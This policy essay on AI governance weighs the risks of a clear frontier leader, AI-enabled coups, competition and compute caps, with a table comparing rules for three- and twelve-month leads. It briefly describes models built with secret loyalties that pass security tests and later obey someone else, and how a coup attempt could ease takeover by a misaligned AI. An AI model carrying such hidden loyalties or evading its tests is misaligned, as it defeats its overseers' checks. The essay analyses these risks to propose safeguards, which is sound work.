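A leader could be dangerous even if its models followed its instructions exactly. A twelve-month lead is about 14 index points, which by the old rule of thumb would let the leader's models handle tasks about seven times as long as anyone else's. A company with sole access to such models could find security flaws in its rivals' and regulators' computers, plan its lobbying far better than its opponents, or make government agencies depend on it. A government could use them to watch its critics or to replace officials who refused improper orders.

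Seizing power has usually required the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 failed partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this protection in three ways:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
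- Developers could build secret loyalties into a model, so that military robots, for example, pass their security tests and later obey somebody else.
- A few people could get exclusive access to superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to set and enforce rules against such misuse, audit models for secret loyalties and share their strongest systems with several independent groups. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise frontier projects more closely and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

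Some of these safeguards are weaker when there is a clear leader. Buying military systems from two suppliers is easy if their models are equally good, but with a twelve-month gap, half of the systems would be a year out of date, and generals would press for an exception. A rule in the model against helping with a coup also offers little protection if one executive can secretly train a version without it. The company would need to require several people to approve any change to its most capable models, and embedded evaluators would need the training records to check that nobody had bypassed this approval step.

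Amodei's June 2026 proposals focus on misuse by governments. According to Ojha's summary in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, they include limits on the domestic use of autonomous weapons, stronger privacy rules, restrictions on data brokers, and a right for citizens to use AI in their dealings with the state. These measures would be useful whichever developer led. A law would also need to include similar protections against the leading company, including a ban on using its unreleased models against legislators, regulators or competitors.

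Keeping more than one public authority able to act would also help. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. If the White House and the leading developer became too close, California could still investigate. A single national project would largely remove that check, because states have little power over federal operations.

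Limits on pace can also spread power. In IFP's version of pacing, if automated AI research passed a danger threshold, it would trigger incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications. More people would then use roughly the same models as the leader, but only if the leader does not withhold its best model.

One commenter on the work by Davidson and colleagues argues that a human attempt to seize power would also make it easier for a misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with enormous power and could not easily use other people to control it. If this is right, safeguards against coups would also reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and a government that centralised development to prevent accidents might increase both risks.

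### Competition as the safeguard

Frazier would prevent a dominant leader from emerging by encouraging as many competitors as possible. One of Frazier's examples is Western Union, which bought its competitors and came to dominate the American telegraph. Around 1883, telegrams cost about three times as much per word in the United States (38 cents for ten words) as in England (25 cents for twenty). Frazier thinks drug regulation has similarly protected established companies, and that strict AI rules could lock in training methods that are less safe than newer ones.

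Competition could also make AI safer if customers can recognise a safe product. When two laboratories offer equally capable models, a large business will prefer the one less likely to cause an accident. Insurers and boards of directors may demand evidence of safety too. With many developers, the whole industry is also less likely to adopt one company's mistaken approach.

But customers mainly protect themselves. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its accounts, but may not pay extra for one that is less likely to help a stranger build a biological weapon. Customers also have no influence over how a laboratory uses a model it does not sell. Frazier concedes that more laboratories at the frontier could make loss of control or theft more likely, but he accepts that risk to avoid stagnation, which he considers a certain harm. The comparison with a telegraph monopoly understates the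 harm a reckless competitor could do, because a monopoly could overcharge people for decades and still leave time for a better technology to replace it, while a catastrophe from AI might not leave that time.

Frazier's practical suggestions are easier to combine with pacing than his general argument. They include public data, shared computing for researchers and start-ups, and joint research on problems such as alignment, modelled on Sematech, a consortium of American chipmakers. Helping new companies reach the frontier makes more sense when a clear leader threatens to dominate the market than when three close rivals are already racing. Joint alignment research would help in both situations. Under a common cap, companies could still compete hard on price, reliability and useful products.

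### A three-month gap and a twelve-month gap

Suppose A scores 174, and B is either three months behind, at 170.5, or twelve months behind, at 160. Both would gain 14 points a year at full speed. If a company may use only 20% of its compute for capability research, it gains 7.7. The table shows the position after a year under four rules, with the time B would then need to reach A's score in brackets:

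| Rule | Three-month gap at the start | Twelve-month gap at the start |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | A ahead by 3.5 points (3 months) | A ahead by 14 points (12 months) |
| 20% cap for both | A ahead by 3.5 points (5.5 months) | A ahead by 14 points (22 months) |
| 20% cap for A only | B ahead by 2.8 points | A ahead by 7.7 points (6.6 months) |
| Ceiling of 178 for both | Level | A ahead by 4 points (3.4 months) |

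**If A leads by three months**, the regulator should choose the cap on both developers. A cap on A alone would let B overtake it in less than seven months, and a ceiling would remove A's lead. Capping both slows both and gives neither a reason to fear the other, as long as neither cheats. If B secretly continued at full speed, it would also catch up with A in just under seven months. Audited compute reports every two weeks would give inspectors about 14 chances to detect this before then. The regulator could add a waiting period as AI did more of the research.

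The regulator should switch to leader-specific rules if company A leads company B by at least 10 points. That is a reasonable trigger because even if the measurement were off by about four points, the companies would not be close. Requiring a gap that large in two consecutive assessments would guard against one unusual result. If AI-led research made A progress 1.5 times as fast as B, the gap would grow from 3.5 points to 10 in about 20 months under the cap, or 11 months without it.

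**With a twelve-month gap**, a common cap would protect A from competition for almost two years and leave it with sole access to the strongest models throughout. The regulator should cap only A at first, require approval before A uses a new model internally, and make A publish its safety methods. Vetted defenders and officials from more than one branch of government should have access to A's best models. B would still need inspectors and ordinary safeguards, since a developer that is behind can also cause a disaster. But B's models would be about as capable as A's were a year earlier, so the regulator would already have some idea of what could go wrong with them.

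Under these rules, the gap would fall to seven points after about 13 months, and A would have gained six months for safety work. The regulator should then apply the cap to both companies, before the race becomes close again. If that took another six months, the gap would shrink to less than four points.

Congress should therefore put both sets of rules and the triggers into the same law. The AI Futures Project similarly warns against waiting to slow down until AI can automate all software engineering. The government might change its mind, or people might not agree that AI has reached that point until it has passed more dangerous ones.

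Foreign developers complicate the second case. If a Chinese company were six months behind A and kept its full speed, it would catch up after about 13 months of a cap on A. A's lead over its closest rival anywhere should therefore trigger the cap, while its lead over its closest American rival could trigger the other duties. A company twelve months ahead of its American rivals and six months ahead of Chinese ones would then have to open its models to inspection, get approval for internal use and share its safety methods, but it would not have to slow down alone.
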